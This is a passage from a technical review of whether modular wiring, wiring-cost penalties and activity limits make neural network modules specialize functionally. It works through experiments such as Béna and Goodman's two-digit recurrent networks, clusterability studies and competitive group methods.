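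If specialization fell by the same amount with each tenfold increase in the number of connections, no value of p would be special. Plotted against Q, however, specialization would stay low over most of the range and rise sharply at the right-hand edge. A logarithmic p axis avoids this distortion. For 25-unit modules, networks with Q above 0.4 take up a fifth of the Q axis but about two thirds of the logarithmic p axis.

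Béna and Goodman plotted their results both ways and found the relationship clearer on the logarithmic axis, where specialization drops as communication becomes dense. The 2025 paper gives no critical value of p. "Extreme sparsity" fairly describes where specialization is strong, but the sharp bend in the plot against Q is not evidence that networks switch from one state to another.

The preprint's thresholds are in terms of p, so this objection does not apply to them. They could still come from F reaching its floor. Once a probe can decode both digits about equally well from both modules, F is near 0 and more connections cannot lower it. F would then be flat over most of the range and rise only once connections were scarce enough to make one digit harder to decode.

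The practical conclusion, that moderately sparse connections are not enough in this network, does not depend on the shape of the curve.

### Why a few connections already carry too much

At p = 0.01, the preprint's network still had 100 connections in each direction to carry a one-bit message. Each connection carries a real number that can change at every time step. If the receiving module could distinguish ten levels of that signal, a single connection could deliver the other module's whole digit in one step. A signal with only two levels would need four steps, since four binary choices give 16 combinations.

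The training loss is no higher when the connections transmit a digit's full identity than when they transmit only its parity. Sending only parity may even be harder to learn, because the sending module has to compute it and keep all other information about the digit out of the signal. If a few connections instead pass on whatever their sending units happen to respond to, the receiving module can compute the parity itself, and it also gets other information about the digit.

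Recurrence adds to the leak. In *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026), the proposal is that modular wiring produces modular function only if paths of several steps through the network also respect the boundaries between modules. The paper suggests measuring this in networks of varying modularity. For two equal modules with evenly spread cross-connections, the count is simple. The share of k-step paths that start in one module and end in the other is

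½ · (1 − (2Q)^k)

At Q = 0.4, 10 percent of one-step paths end in the other module, but 34 percent of five-step paths do. At Q = 0.49, the shares are 1 percent and about 5 percent. A network that looks well separated over one step may therefore be considerably less so over five. These figures are based on the number of paths and ignore weights, so they only indicate where signals can go.

So p limits information only crudely. Béna and Goodman note that a network of spiking units would have a very different bandwidth, and noisy connections would presumably carry less information. We should not expect a threshold of p = 0.01 to hold for either kind of network.

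An alternative to limiting connections is to penalize shared information directly. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) did this by adding a penalty on the mutual information between two groups of units in one recurrent network. In one task, the network had to separate the signals of two chaotic systems, the Rössler and Lorenz systems. One group came to connect mainly to the Rössler output and the other mainly to the Lorenz output.

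An index of how far the two groups' output weights had separated averaged 0.173 with the penalty and 0.021 without it. The difference was statistically significant, but the standard deviation with the penalty was 0.151, and in some networks the groups separated only partly. A modularity index based on correlations between units' activity, rather than on connections, averaged 0.375. The experiment supports the idea that information matters more than the number of connections. It does not show whether penalizing information works better than cutting connections, because it used a different task, different units and different measures.

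### The specialized networks are less accurate

Test accuracy in the 25-unit networks rose with p, which Béna and Goodman find unsurprising because more connections mean more parameters. They report that accuracy stayed above chance and below its ceiling throughout. Accuracy was only about 60 percent when communication was very sparse.

On this task, a network that recognized both digits perfectly could score 60 percent without any communication by always giving the digit that is correct when the parities differ. Real networks also misread some digits, so an accuracy of 60 percent suggests a little successful communication, but not much. The networks with the highest specialization scores had made the least progress on the part of the task that requires cooperation.

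One connection each way would be enough in principle, so the low accuracy comes from training not finding a solution that works. In the one-bit solution, the sending unit would have to learn to detect parity. With separate readouts, the receiving module's error can train that unit only through the single weight between them. With more connections, the error can train more units through more routes.

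The sparsest networks in the main result are specialized mostly in the sense that each module has information about its own digit and little about the other. This happens when two modules receive different pictures and barely communicate, so it does not necessarily mean that training found the efficient division of labor, in which each module recognizes its digit and sends a parity bit.

### Inputs and module size

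Each module receives its own picture of a digit. Two unconnected modules would therefore be perfectly specialized without any training, because neither would have access to the other's digit. Adding connections can only reduce that specialization. Béna and Goodman found that specialization in these networks depended mainly on the total number of connections between the modules.

Shared inputs are a harder test, because each module receives both pictures and could recognize both digits by itself. Specialization was much lower in this arrangement but did not disappear. Module size mattered most here, and the modules specialized when each had too few units to recognize both digits.

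This is the better evidence that scarcity can create a division of labor, because the wiring does not favor either assignment of digits to modules, so the split has to come from training. It also makes sense that the number of cross-connections matters less, since a module that receives both pictures can identify the second digit without them.

This result is compatible with the toy models of superposition, in which a shortage of units led features to share them, because it concerns whole modules rather than individual units. A small module can stop processing one digit entirely while each of its units still responds to several features of the other. Béna and Goodman scored whole modules, so their results don't show whether the individual units became more or less specialized.

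The charts that compare module size, number of connections and correlation use a logarithmic color scale that goes down to a specialization of 0.01. A pattern can therefore look clear in these charts even if most of the specialization is very weak.

### Readouts and the final layer

In networks with separate inputs, the two modules specialized more when they shared a readout. Béna and Goodman suggest that the shared readout coordinates the modules, and report that specialization then appeared under less extreme constraints. So the sparsity needed for modules to specialize depends partly on whether they share a readout.

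When each module had its own readout, the modules competed to give the answer, and one often became the main decision-making module. This tendency grew stronger with more connections. Training may reinforce it, because only the module that produces the answer receives the error directly.

A module that makes all the decisions needs information about both digits, which lowers the specialization score. Suppose probes can identify both digits from the deciding module with 95 percent accuracy, but can identify only the other module's own digit from that module, also with 95 percent accuracy. The first module scores 0 and the second scores 0.94 in favor of its own digit, so F is 0.47, about half of what two modules as specialized as the second would get. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that their measures miss this kind of specialization, in which one module decides and the other supplies context.

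Adding a bottleneck layer of five units between the modules and the readout also increased specialization. The paper's tentative explanation is that the bottleneck limits how much the output layer can compute, which leaves most of the computation to the modules. If the output layer could compute more, the modules could pass on partly processed information, and neither would need to finish recognizing anything.

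### Correlated digits

These results depend on the digits varying independently. When Béna and Goodman made the two pictures show the same digit more often, specialization fell, and with a high enough correlation it did not emerge. This is partly due to how specialization is measured. If the digits were always equal, a probe that could predict one from a module's activity could predict the other equally well, so F would be 0 regardless of how the network processed them.

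Using letters instead of digits, with the two letters drawn from separate sets, had the opposite effect. Learning to recognize one set then helps less with recognizing the other, and a module that handles both needs more capacity.

### Specialization changes from step to step

A single score for a network doesn't show what happens while it runs. Béna and Goodman also measured specialization at every time step. Their networks had separate inputs, a common readout, and 1, 10 or 100 connections between 25-unit modules, and they controlled when the modules began to communicate.

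Before the modules began to communicate, each had information only about its own picture. In networks with many connections, specialization collapsed as soon as the modules exchanged signals, and it fell no further. The pictures did not change, so the first exchange could carry almost all the information the modules had to send.

To test this explanation, they added noise that changed at every step, mixing each picture with material from other pictures. Each step now provided some new information about the digit, and specialization in densely connected modules kept declining after the initial drop. With more noise, continued communication was more useful and the decline was steeper.

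In a third version, each input was pure noise until its digit appeared at a random moment, and the connections stayed open throughout. Neither module was specialized before a digit appeared. If only the first digit was visible, both modules began to specialize on it, because the second module had nothing else to respond to. Once both digits were visible, each module shifted towards its own digit, and then specialization gradually declined again. These changes were all faster in densely connected networks.

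The same network with the same weights could therefore count as specialized at one step and mixed a few steps later. An ablation that removes a module for the entire run would not reveal these changes. A connection threshold measured at the end of a run depends on the run's length and on when the modules could communicate. Béna and Goodman conclude that a fixed label for each module is too simple even for this network.

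### A looser limit when networks learn tasks in sequence

Other experiments have found benefits from modular structure with far more connections. *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (2026) studied networks that learn tasks one after another, where new learning can overwrite earlier learning. With modules of 25 units, it compared connection fractions of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, both in networks that sent each task to its own module and in networks whose modules shared their input.

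Up to a fraction of 0.5, modular networks with low-dimensional activity still had less interference between tasks. The overlap between two tasks' directions of activity also still depended in an orderly way on how similar the tasks were. Near a fraction of 1, the tasks became more entangled and this relationship weakened. For two equal modules, a fraction of 0.5 corresponds to a Q of only 0.17.

This is compatible with Béna and Goodman's result because the measures are very different. Two tasks can interfere little even if each module contains information about both, as long as the information lies in different directions of activity. A probe trained to detect the second task would still succeed, which would count as weak specialization. Partial separation may be enough if the main goal is for a network to keep old skills while it learns new ones, but inspecting or removing one module on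 its own would require meeting the stricter, probe-based standard.

The comparison also includes no fractions between zero and 0.3 (about 188 connections each way between 25-unit modules). Béna and Goodman's measures changed most at fractions far below 0.3, so the missing range would be the most informative.

### What two modules can establish

The experimenters set p themselves and trained otherwise comparable networks at each value, so the wiring caused the differences in specialization. Observing a finished network would support that conclusion less directly. One well-controlled counterexample is enough to refute the general claim that modular wiring guarantees specialized function. This matters for neuroscience, where researchers can map a brain region's wiring more easily than they can establish what the region does.

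The positive finding, that scarce connections and small modules bring specialization, is harder to generalize. It comes from pairs of small recurrent networks that learned simple recognition tasks through standard training on labeled examples. Béna and Goodman argue that if a fixed notion of specialization fails in such a simple network, it will probably fail in complex ones. But they also suggest that the simplicity may itself prevent specialization. They point to other studies in which training on several tasks or in changing environments favored modular solutions.

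Values of Q from this network also can't be compared directly with those from a larger one, because the maximum Q depends on the number of modules. With g equal modules, the maximum is 1 − 1/g, which is 0.5 for two modules and 0.9 for ten. At Q = 0.4, a unit in a two-module network has 10 percent of its connections outside its own module. In a network of ten equal modules that are dense inside, half of a unit's connections are outside its module at the same Q. The connection fraction is one in nine in both networks, but each unit in the larger network has nine other modules to connect to instead of one.

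The measures also rely on the experimenter having drawn the boundary in the right place. If a network with many cross-connections formed two specialized groups, each split evenly between the modules, F could be close to zero. Béna and Goodman say that they may have missed specialized structures of this kind. The work of Saha and colleagues suggests that in tanh networks such as the preprint's, the functional parts may even be directions of activity that do not match any set of units. A low score on these measures therefore shows that these two modules did not divide these two digits, but the network may have divided the work some other way.

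Specialized modules may also bring fewer benefits than designers hope. Béna and Goodman cite earlier studies in which networks with specialized parts did not always recombine them to handle new tasks, a commonly hoped-for benefit. Their own experiment does not test recombination, because the network learns only one overall task.

This design cannot show how modules arise, because the experimenters built them in. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) reports that a sparsity penalty can produce functional modules in networks with no preset boundaries. Other researchers have obtained modular wiring by penalizing connections, although Béna and Goodman point out that two such studies needed an additional training technique.

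## Small networks: penalties on wiring

Instead of fixing the modules in advance, a designer can charge for connections and see whether modules form. In a trained network, the charge is an extra term in the loss:

task loss + λ · Σ (length of connection) · |weight|

The sum covers every connection, and λ sets how strongly wiring is penalized relative to errors. If all lengths are equal, this is the ordinary L1 penalty on the absolute size of weights. If lengths differ, each unit needs a position in space, and a long connection has to reduce errors more than a short one to offset its penalty. Units that depend heavily on each other should then end up close together, with few connections between groups. Simulated evolution can apply the same pressure by giving more offspring to networks with lower wiring penalties.

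### A two-sided retina

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved networks with eight input pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side count as objects, and the network has to detect whether both sides contain one. It can classify each side separately and then combine the two results, but the task doesn't require this.

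The networks had at most 14 hidden units and mutated at random in populations of 1,000 for 25,000 generations. In 50 runs, Clune and colleagues selected only for accuracy. In another 50, they also selected for a low total squared length of connections, although length counted in only a quarter of the comparisons between networks.

| Result | Accuracy only | Accuracy and wiring cost |
|---|---|---|
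| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs in which the most modular division of the wiring separates left from right inputs | 0% | 56% |
| Runs in which one unit answers perfectly for the left side and another for the right | 0% | 39% |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt when the question changes from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |

The higher Q is weak evidence about function. Clune and colleagues found that networks that incur a small wiring penalty tend to have a high Q even when their connections are random and they solve no task. The penalty also raised Q on a task with no separate parts, reporting whether any four of the eight pixels were on. The 56 percent figure also describes wiring rather than function. The direct evidence of a division of labor is the units that answer perfectly for one side, which appeared in fewer than half the runs.

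When mutations deleted connections ten times as often as they added them, the networks ended up neither sparser nor more modular, so the pressure toward sparsity and modularity had to come from selection. Penalizing the number of connections gave similar results to penalizing their length.

Networks evolved with the wiring penalty were more accurate than those evolved without it, which is unusual in this field. Clune and colleagues suggest this is because networks with fewer connections have fewer parameters to optimize. They also found networks with perfect accuracy at many levels of modularity, so selecting for accuracy alone did not favor modular ones. The penalty may therefore have improved accuracy because good networks are hard to find by random mutation, and the gain may not carry over to other kinds of training.

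*The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) found that a connection cost also led networks to form modules made of smaller modules. Without the cost, these nested modules did not form even when the task had such a structure.

### Trained networks need more than a price

The idea predates these evolutionary experiments. In *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections*, Jacobs and Jordan (1992) asked whether the brain's modules could arise during development, and found that a preference for short connections made their simulated networks more modular. But the effect seems to have depended on their learning algorithm, since Clune and colleagues report that later work with other algorithms did not reproduce it.

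Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, identified one reason a length penalty can fall short. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes weights in small steps, which can leave a unit stuck far from the units it works with. Their method, *brain-inspired modular training*, therefore also swaps units at regular intervals. It takes the units with the largest total weights in each layer and swaps each one with whichever unit in that layer would shorten the wiring most. Each unit keeps its weights when it moves, so the swap does not change what the network computes.

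On a small regression problem, an L1 penalty alone produced a sparse network that was not modular. Combining a penalty on connection length with neuron swaps produced two parallel modules.

The method barely reduced accuracy on tasks with discrete answers. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent on three of them and fell from 98.5 to 98.0 percent on handwritten digits. For networks that had to reproduce mathematical formulas, error rose by about a quarter on one set of formulas, nearly eightfold on another and elevenfold on a third, but it stayed below 0.01 on all three.

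Whether these modules have separate jobs depends on the task. In one test, the first output depended only on inputs 2 and 4, and the second only on inputs 1 and 3. The network split into two unconnected halves, one for each output. This is real specialization, but a fairly easy case, since any connection between the halves would increase the penalty without improving accuracy.

A network trained on modular addition, in this case adding two numbers and giving the remainder after division by 59, formed three clearly separate modules. Removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100 percent to between 15 and 34 percent. Liu and colleagues compare the modules to voters whose combined votes correct errors. If that is right, all three perform the same task rather than separate subtasks, even though the wiring diagram looks just as modular as in the formula task.

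The difference between wiring and function is clearer in recurrent networks. *AI system self-organises to develop features of brains of complex organisms* (2023), an announcement from the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, describes a study in which Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues placed the units of a recurrent network in a simulated physical space. Their penalty combined the distance between two units with a communication term, which reflects how easily signals can travel between them along all the paths in the network.

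The networks learned to solve an inference task, and their wiring became modular, with units of similar function close together. But individual units used a mixed code, which Achterberg and colleagues regard as energetically efficient. A penalty on wiring can therefore group units with similar functions without making individual units specialize.

In a follow-up, *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024) found that the spatial and communication constraints lead to a particular, highly ordered kind of modular wiring that baseline networks do not develop. They also found it in networks of spiking units. The order makes the wiring easier to interpret in terms of the constraints, but it does not show what each group of units computes.

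### Looking for clusters in ordinary networks

Networks without positions or preset groups can also contain clusters. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a trained network as a graph in which the absolute weight gives the strength of each connection. An algorithm then divides the units into 12 clusters, aiming for a low *n-cut*:

n-cut = Σ (weight of connections leaving the cluster) / (weight of all connections attached to its units)

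The sum runs over the clusters. Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives roughly the share of connection weight that leaves its cluster, so lower values mean better-separated clusters. A few large weights among many small ones can create clusters by chance, so Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer and measured the n-cut again.

Ordinary fully connected networks trained on images usually had a lower n-cut than nearly all of their shuffled versions, as did every large network tested that other researchers had trained on ImageNet photographs. Dropout, a training method that randomly silences units, made the fully connected networks more clusterable still. L1 penalties often made networks less clusterable relative to their shuffled versions, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding that sparsity without a distance penalty did not produce modules.

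Filan and colleagues also added a penalty that directly encourages clusters. They tested it on small networks that classify digits, with and without *pruning*, which here removes 90 percent of the weights.

| Cluster penalty | Pruning | n-cut | Average n-cut after shuffling | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10.02 | 10.04 | 95.7% |
| No | Yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 93.4% |
| Yes | No | 8.93 | 8.14 | 95.9% |
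| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 89.6% |

Without pruning, the penalty did not reduce accuracy, but the networks were less clusterable than their shuffled versions. In this case, the penalty apparently affected clusterability by changing the sizes of the weights rather than by arranging them into clusters. With pruning, the arrangement did affect clusterability, and accuracy fell by nearly four points. Even then, about 46 percent of the connection weight ran between clusters, far more than in the two-module networks that specialized strongly.

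One of their tests resembles the two-digit task. Networks received two half-width digits side by side and had to output the last digit of their sum. These networks beat their shuffled versions by a wider margin than networks did when their two digits were always the same, as expected if different units handled each side. Their n-cut was not lower overall, though, and the experiment did not check which units handled which digit.

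Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested what such clusters do. They removed each cluster's units from one layer at a time and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing each of 19 random, equally large groups of units from that layer. More clusters than expected were unusually important, although the typical cluster was often no more important than a random group.

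The damage was spread across classes of image. In VGG-16, a large image classifier, removing a typical cluster found from the weights reduced accuracy by roughly 50 percent more than removing a random group did, but the gap between the most and least affected classes was about a third smaller. A cluster might still have a subtask that serves many classes, such as detecting a texture. Hod and colleagues found some support for this, since in most networks a single artificial image could activate a whole cluster more strongly than it could a random group. However, their method does not identify the subtask or show that other clusters lack it.

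### Training the clusters in

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, skipped the search for clusters. They divided the units into equal groups in advance and rewarded the network for keeping its weights inside them. Their measure of clusterability is

C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

and training minimizes the task loss minus λ · C. With four clusters, a network with evenly spread weights has a C of 0.25. Fine-tuning Pythia-70m, a small language model, for two passes through the data raised C from 0.24 to 0.97.

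The clusters are less separate than a C of 0.97 might imply, because C uses squared weights, and small weights contribute very little once squared. Three quarters of the possible connections run between the four clusters. If all of these have one size and all the connections inside clusters have another, a C of 0.97 means that a weight between clusters is about a ninth as large as a weight inside one. The weights between clusters then still make up about a quarter of the total absolute weight. A high C therefore does not guarantee that the clusters exchange little information, since the two-module experiments showed that a few connections can carry far more than a task requires.

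The best evidence for distinct subtasks comes from an image classifier with ten classes and four clusters. Golechha and colleagues ran the network with only one cluster on, and then with only that cluster off. One cluster could recognize deer by itself, and the network could not recognize deer without it. The same was true of another cluster for trucks. This is close to a double dissociation, although not every class depended so clearly on one cluster.

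They also pruned both networks separately for each class to find the smallest circuit that still recognized that class. Circuits in the ordinary network had on average 61 percent more parameters than those in the clustered one. Part of this difference may arise because the penalty had already shrunk many weights, which left less to prune. A useful comparison would have been a network made equally sparse by an ordinary penalty.

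By contrast, the groups in Rossigneux and Haroun's clustered classifier, the baseline for their competing groups, carried almost no information about the class. The two studies used different measures, so they do not strictly contradict each other. Still, the deer and truck clusters show that specialization can happen under this kind of penalty, but not that it usually does.

The language-model result looks more like redundancy. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on Wikipedia text, with four clusters in the blocks that process each token separately. They took samples that the intact model predicted correctly and tested each cluster with the other three switched off. About 30 percent of the samples needed more than one cluster in the ordinary model, compared with about 1 percent in the clustered model.

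According to the main text, this means that most samples need only one or two clusters. By the appendix's definition, though, typically only one cluster in the clustered model failed on its own, while each of the other three succeeded. If the clusters had distinct subtasks, one would succeed and three would fail. Either several clusters had learned the same thing, or those predictions hardly depended on the clustered units.

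Golechha and colleagues report no overall loss of performance on the tasks they tried. In GPT-2, they measured how far clusterability in each layer could rise before performance began to fall, but they did not show how much accuracy would fall with further separation.

### Wiring costs in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly been about which kind of penalty produces modular wiring and how strong it should be. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) trains reinforcement learning networks with a penalty that grows with the logarithm of a weight's size. An L1 penalty is the same for one weight of 2 as for two weights of 1, whereas the logarithmic penalty is smaller for the single large weight and so favors fewer connections. In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025), modularity kept rising with the strength of the penalty only if the penalty depended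 on distance. Otherwise, it stopped rising beyond a moderate strength.

*Paying the price for reach* (2025) varied the strength of spatial pressure and the number of units in recurrent networks, and found that the best strength also depended on the number of units. A λ that works in a small network may therefore be wrong for a larger one. *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks* (Zhang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) tested wiring costs on four types of recurrent network with 131 units each, making them many times larger than the retina networks but still tiny compared with a language model.

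Networks can reduce their wiring without becoming more modular. *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026) evolved recurrent networks to predict chaotic systems. The best networks all had similar modularity, which stayed in the same range as evolution reduced their wiring. In *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, the wiring of networks with a brain-like layout first came to match their geometry, then partly lost that match as the networks learned the task. Some of the structure in a spatial network may therefore reflect the positions of its units rather than their functions.

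Functional groups can also form without matching groups in the wiring. In *Growing Brains* (2023), Liu, Khona and colleagues describe ordinary recurrent networks whose units form groups that share subtasks, but the units in each group are neither strongly connected nor close together. They used brain-inspired modular training to make the functional groups match the wiring. They argue that functional groups without matching wiring can change with the input, while groups that the wiring also supports give the network a more robust basis for solving the same subtasks again.

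## Small networks: limits on how many units may be active

A designer can also leave the wiring alone and limit how many units respond to any one input. The mildest limit is a penalty on the absolute value of activity, which favors specialized units only if the variables in the data are themselves sparse. It also ignores how activity is spread. Two units with activities of 1 and 1 incur the same penalty as two with activities of 2 and 0. Aljundi, Rohrbach and Tuytelaars (2018), in *Selfless Sequential Learning*, penalized units for being active together instead:

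Σ hᵢ · hⱼ, averaged over inputs

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different units, and h is a unit's activity. The penalty is now 2 for the even pair and 0 for the uneven one. It pushes each unit down in proportion to the activity of the others. If two units have activities of 3 and 1, it pushes the weaker one down three times as hard as the stronger one, so the gap between them grows. Neuroscientists call the corresponding process in the brain lateral inhibition.

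*Top-k selection* is a hard limit. The layer computes every unit's activity, keeps the k highest values and sets the rest to zero. *Winner-take-all* layers do this within small blocks, leaving one active unit per block. Whole groups of units can also compete, and every unit in the winning group stays active.

### Why early winners keep winning

When a hard limit sets a unit to zero, the unit contributes nothing to the output, so the task error provides no gradient for it. Only the units that stay active for an input learn from it, and they become better at responding to that input. A unit that starts with a slight advantage on pictures of sevens will therefore stay active for more of them and improve further.

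*Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units* (Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this feedback in a network that sums the outputs of several linear modules, each multiplied by a trainable number called a gate. A module's weights change at a rate proportional to its gate, and the gate changes at a rate that depends on how well the module's output matches the remaining error. A module therefore learns faster when its gate is open, and the gate opens faster if the module has already learned the current task.

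They trained two such modules on two tasks in alternating blocks. When the gates adapted quickly and penalties kept them non-negative and limited their total size, each module specialized in one task. Without those conditions, both modules adapted to the current task and overwrote what they had learned about the other task.

The same feedback can lead to *collapse*, in which one module is chosen for nearly every input. Chaudhari and colleagues trained three copies of a toy model with two features and three experts, starting the router differently each time. One copy ended training with every input sent to one expert and a loss of 0.08, although the copies that used two and three experts reached 0.04 and 0.025.

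In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) trained about 20,000 small networks on data generated by 2 to 32 known rules. The modular networks had one module per rule and learned from the task loss alone how much weight to give each module. They underused some modules and mixed rules within others, and both problems grew with the number of rules. Networks in which the experimenters assigned each rule its own module were usually more accurate, especially with many rules, so training had failed to find a solution with a lower loss. All modules could contribute to every answer, though, so these results concern modular designs in general rather than hard limits on activity.

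Balanced use alone would not have made the modules specialize either. Mittal and colleagues point out that choosing modules at random uses them all equally without any specialization.

Single units have similar problems under top-k selection. Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, describe "dead" units that are never selected and "greedy" units that always are, usually because their weights are larger. To prevent this, they started training with every unit active and lowered k gradually, and they kept every unit's weights at the same overall size. Their networks learned ten classes of image, two at a time, with 10 of 1,000 units active. Final accuracy was 63 percent, compared with 35 percent without the gradual lowering of k and 20 percent without equal weight sizes, which is also what a network would score if it remembered only the last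 two classes.

The training algorithm also affects accuracy. Adam, a common one, uses running averages of past gradients, so it keeps changing units after they stop winning. Accuracy with Adam was only 23 percent.

### Forgetting as indirect evidence

If each task uses its own units, learning a new task should reduce performance on old tasks less. Bricken and colleagues found less forgetting with a smaller k, the number of units allowed to be active, but they also note that a very small k lowers accuracy when a network learns all classes together.

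Aljundi and colleagues tested inhibition on five versions of a digit task, each with the pixels scrambled differently. Average accuracy after the last version rose from 92.7 to 95.8 percent, close to the 97.3 percent of a network trained on all five at once. On ten groups of photographs, inhibition alone raised accuracy only from 55.1 to 55.3 percent. These tasks share visual features, so units from old tasks were often active on new ones and suppressed unused units that the new tasks could have taken over. Exempting units that mattered to earlier tasks raised accuracy to 61.0 percent, and limiting inhibition mainly to neighboring units raised it to 63.3 percent.

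All of these networks also used a separate method to protect important weights. The strongest inhibition kept the networks from reaching their best accuracy on tasks. Aljundi and colleagues left out dropout because it encourages redundant units.

In *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*, Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014) recorded which units were active for each picture, but not how active they were, and classified new pictures by finding the most similar patterns. For a winner-take-all network, this method made 154 errors on 10,000 handwritten digits, compared with 142 for the network's own output. The patterns also settled early in training. On average, a unit switched on or off for up to 20 percent of the pictures between early passes through the data, but for under 5 percent after about three passes.

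This does not show that single units had specialized, because a pattern over hundreds of units can identify a digit even if each unit responds to several digits. An ordinary ReLU network did about as well on the same test. It made 158 errors when only its patterns were used and 161 when its output was used. On a harder set of photographs with 100 classes, using only the patterns raised the error of another competitive network from 34.5 to 43.6 percent.

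### Groups that compete for images

Rossigneux and Haroun made preset groups of units compete inside an image classifier. Their method, *sparse competitive modules*, computes the activity of a whole layer, then measures each group's energy, which is the square root of the sum of its squared activities. The group with the highest energy stays on, and the others output zero. The method has no separate router to select the group.

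To keep one group from taking everything, they also converted the energies into probabilities q, with higher energy giving higher probability, and trained the network to minimize

task loss + 0.1 · (average entropy of q per image − entropy of the average q)

Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread. The first entropy term rewards a sharp choice of group for each image, and the second rewards balanced use of the groups across images. With four groups, entropy ranges from 0 to ln 4, or 1.39. If every image goes to the same group, both terms are 0. If all groups have equal probability for every image, both terms are 1.39 and cancel. Choices that are sharp for each image and balanced across images give 0 − 1.39 = −1.39, the lowest possible value.

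Neither term uses class labels. A split by background color would satisfy them as well as a split by object type, so any link between groups and classes has to come from the features the network learns for its task.

In most experiments, the groups also competed for units, so each could take a larger share of a fixed total width. Units near a boundary belonged partly to two groups. With four groups, this competition raised the mutual information between class and winning group from 0.41 to 0.64 nats and made little difference to accuracy.

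The main test used ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and applied the competition to the second of three fully connected hidden layers, called fc2. Accuracy was 57.8 percent with the competition and 58.8 percent for the ordinary network. Mutual information rose from 0.04 to 0.65, a little under half of the maximum of 1.39 for four groups. Two random selections of 100 classes gave similar results.

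Using more groups leaves a smaller part of the layer active for each image:

| Groups | Accuracy, competing groups | Accuracy, separate trained router | Mutual information, competing groups | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57.9% | 57.6% | 0.64 | 46% |
| 8 | 57.8% | 55.5% | 0.89 | 43% |
| 16 | 56.8% | 51.0% | 1.30 | 47% |

Mutual information and its maximum both doubled between 4 and 16 groups, so mutual information as a share of its maximum hardly changed. By this measure, the extra scarcity divided the classes more finely but not more cleanly. In the version with fixed group widths, the share rose from 30 to 42 percent.

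The finer divisions partly followed the coarser ones. Two classes that shared a group in a four-group network also shared one in a separately trained eight-group network 28 percent of the time. The rate would be about 14 percent by chance and about 48 percent if the eight groups were exact halves of the four.

The effect also depended on depth. With four groups, mutual information rose from 0.41 in the first hidden layer (fc1) to 0.50 in fc2 and 0.66 in fc3. Rossigneux and Haroun suggest that early features are still too general to divide up by class. They report that accuracy fell by 3.04 points for fc1, but the accuracies in their table, 58.80 and 57.16 percent, differ by only 1.64 points. Competition in fc3, or in fc2 and fc3 together, slightly raised accuracy. These are single runs, and the baselines range from 57.9 to 58.8 percent, so a gain of a few tenths of a point is weak evidence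 of an improvement.

In two other kinds of image classifier, ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny, mutual information reached 1.07 to 1.13, and accuracy stayed within a point of that of the ordinary networks.

### Running the groups alone or together

Groups that had all been active together during training were unreliable when run one at a time.

Networks trained with one active group had the opposite problem. Turning on all four groups instead of one lowered accuracy from 58.1 to 53.5 percent with competition in fc2, and from 59.4 to 36.2 percent with competition in both fc2 and fc3. Groups trained to be active alone apparently interfere with each other when their outputs reach the next layer together.

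### Evidence from removing groups

In their removal test, Rossigneux and Haroun compare the accuracy lost on a group's own classes, the ones it wins most often, with the accuracy lost on all other classes. The table gives the difference in percentage points for two layers.

| Network | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|
| Competing groups | 10.99 | 18.15 |
| Weights clustered by a penalty | 21.90 | 13.89 |
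| Ordinary | 10.58 | 6.77 |

In fc2, the competing and ordinary networks hardly differed. The clustered network had the largest difference there, but its groups divided the classes very unevenly. One group had 69 of the 100 classes and another had only 3.

The causal evidence for specialization therefore comes from fc3. There, the competing groups each had 23 to 28 classes. The smallest difference for any group was 11.9 points, while the largest in the ordinary network was 8.9 points. These results come from one training run per method.

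Even in fc3, removing a group lowered accuracy on its own classes by only about 27 percentage points, in a network that was 59 percent accurate overall. Either many images of those classes went to other groups anyway, or another group could partly take over.

### Softmax linear units

Competition can also be gradual, with strong units suppressing weak ones without turning them off. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, built this into language models by changing the activation function in the layers that process each token separately:

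SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1 and gives large numbers disproportionately large shares. Multiplying each input by its share leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). This weakens features spread over many units much more than features that use one unit.

The new function alone made units easier to interpret but reduced performance to that of an ordinary model 30 to 50 percent smaller. Adding layer normalization, which rescales the layer's activity to a standard size, restored performance to that of an ordinary model within about 5 percent of the same size.

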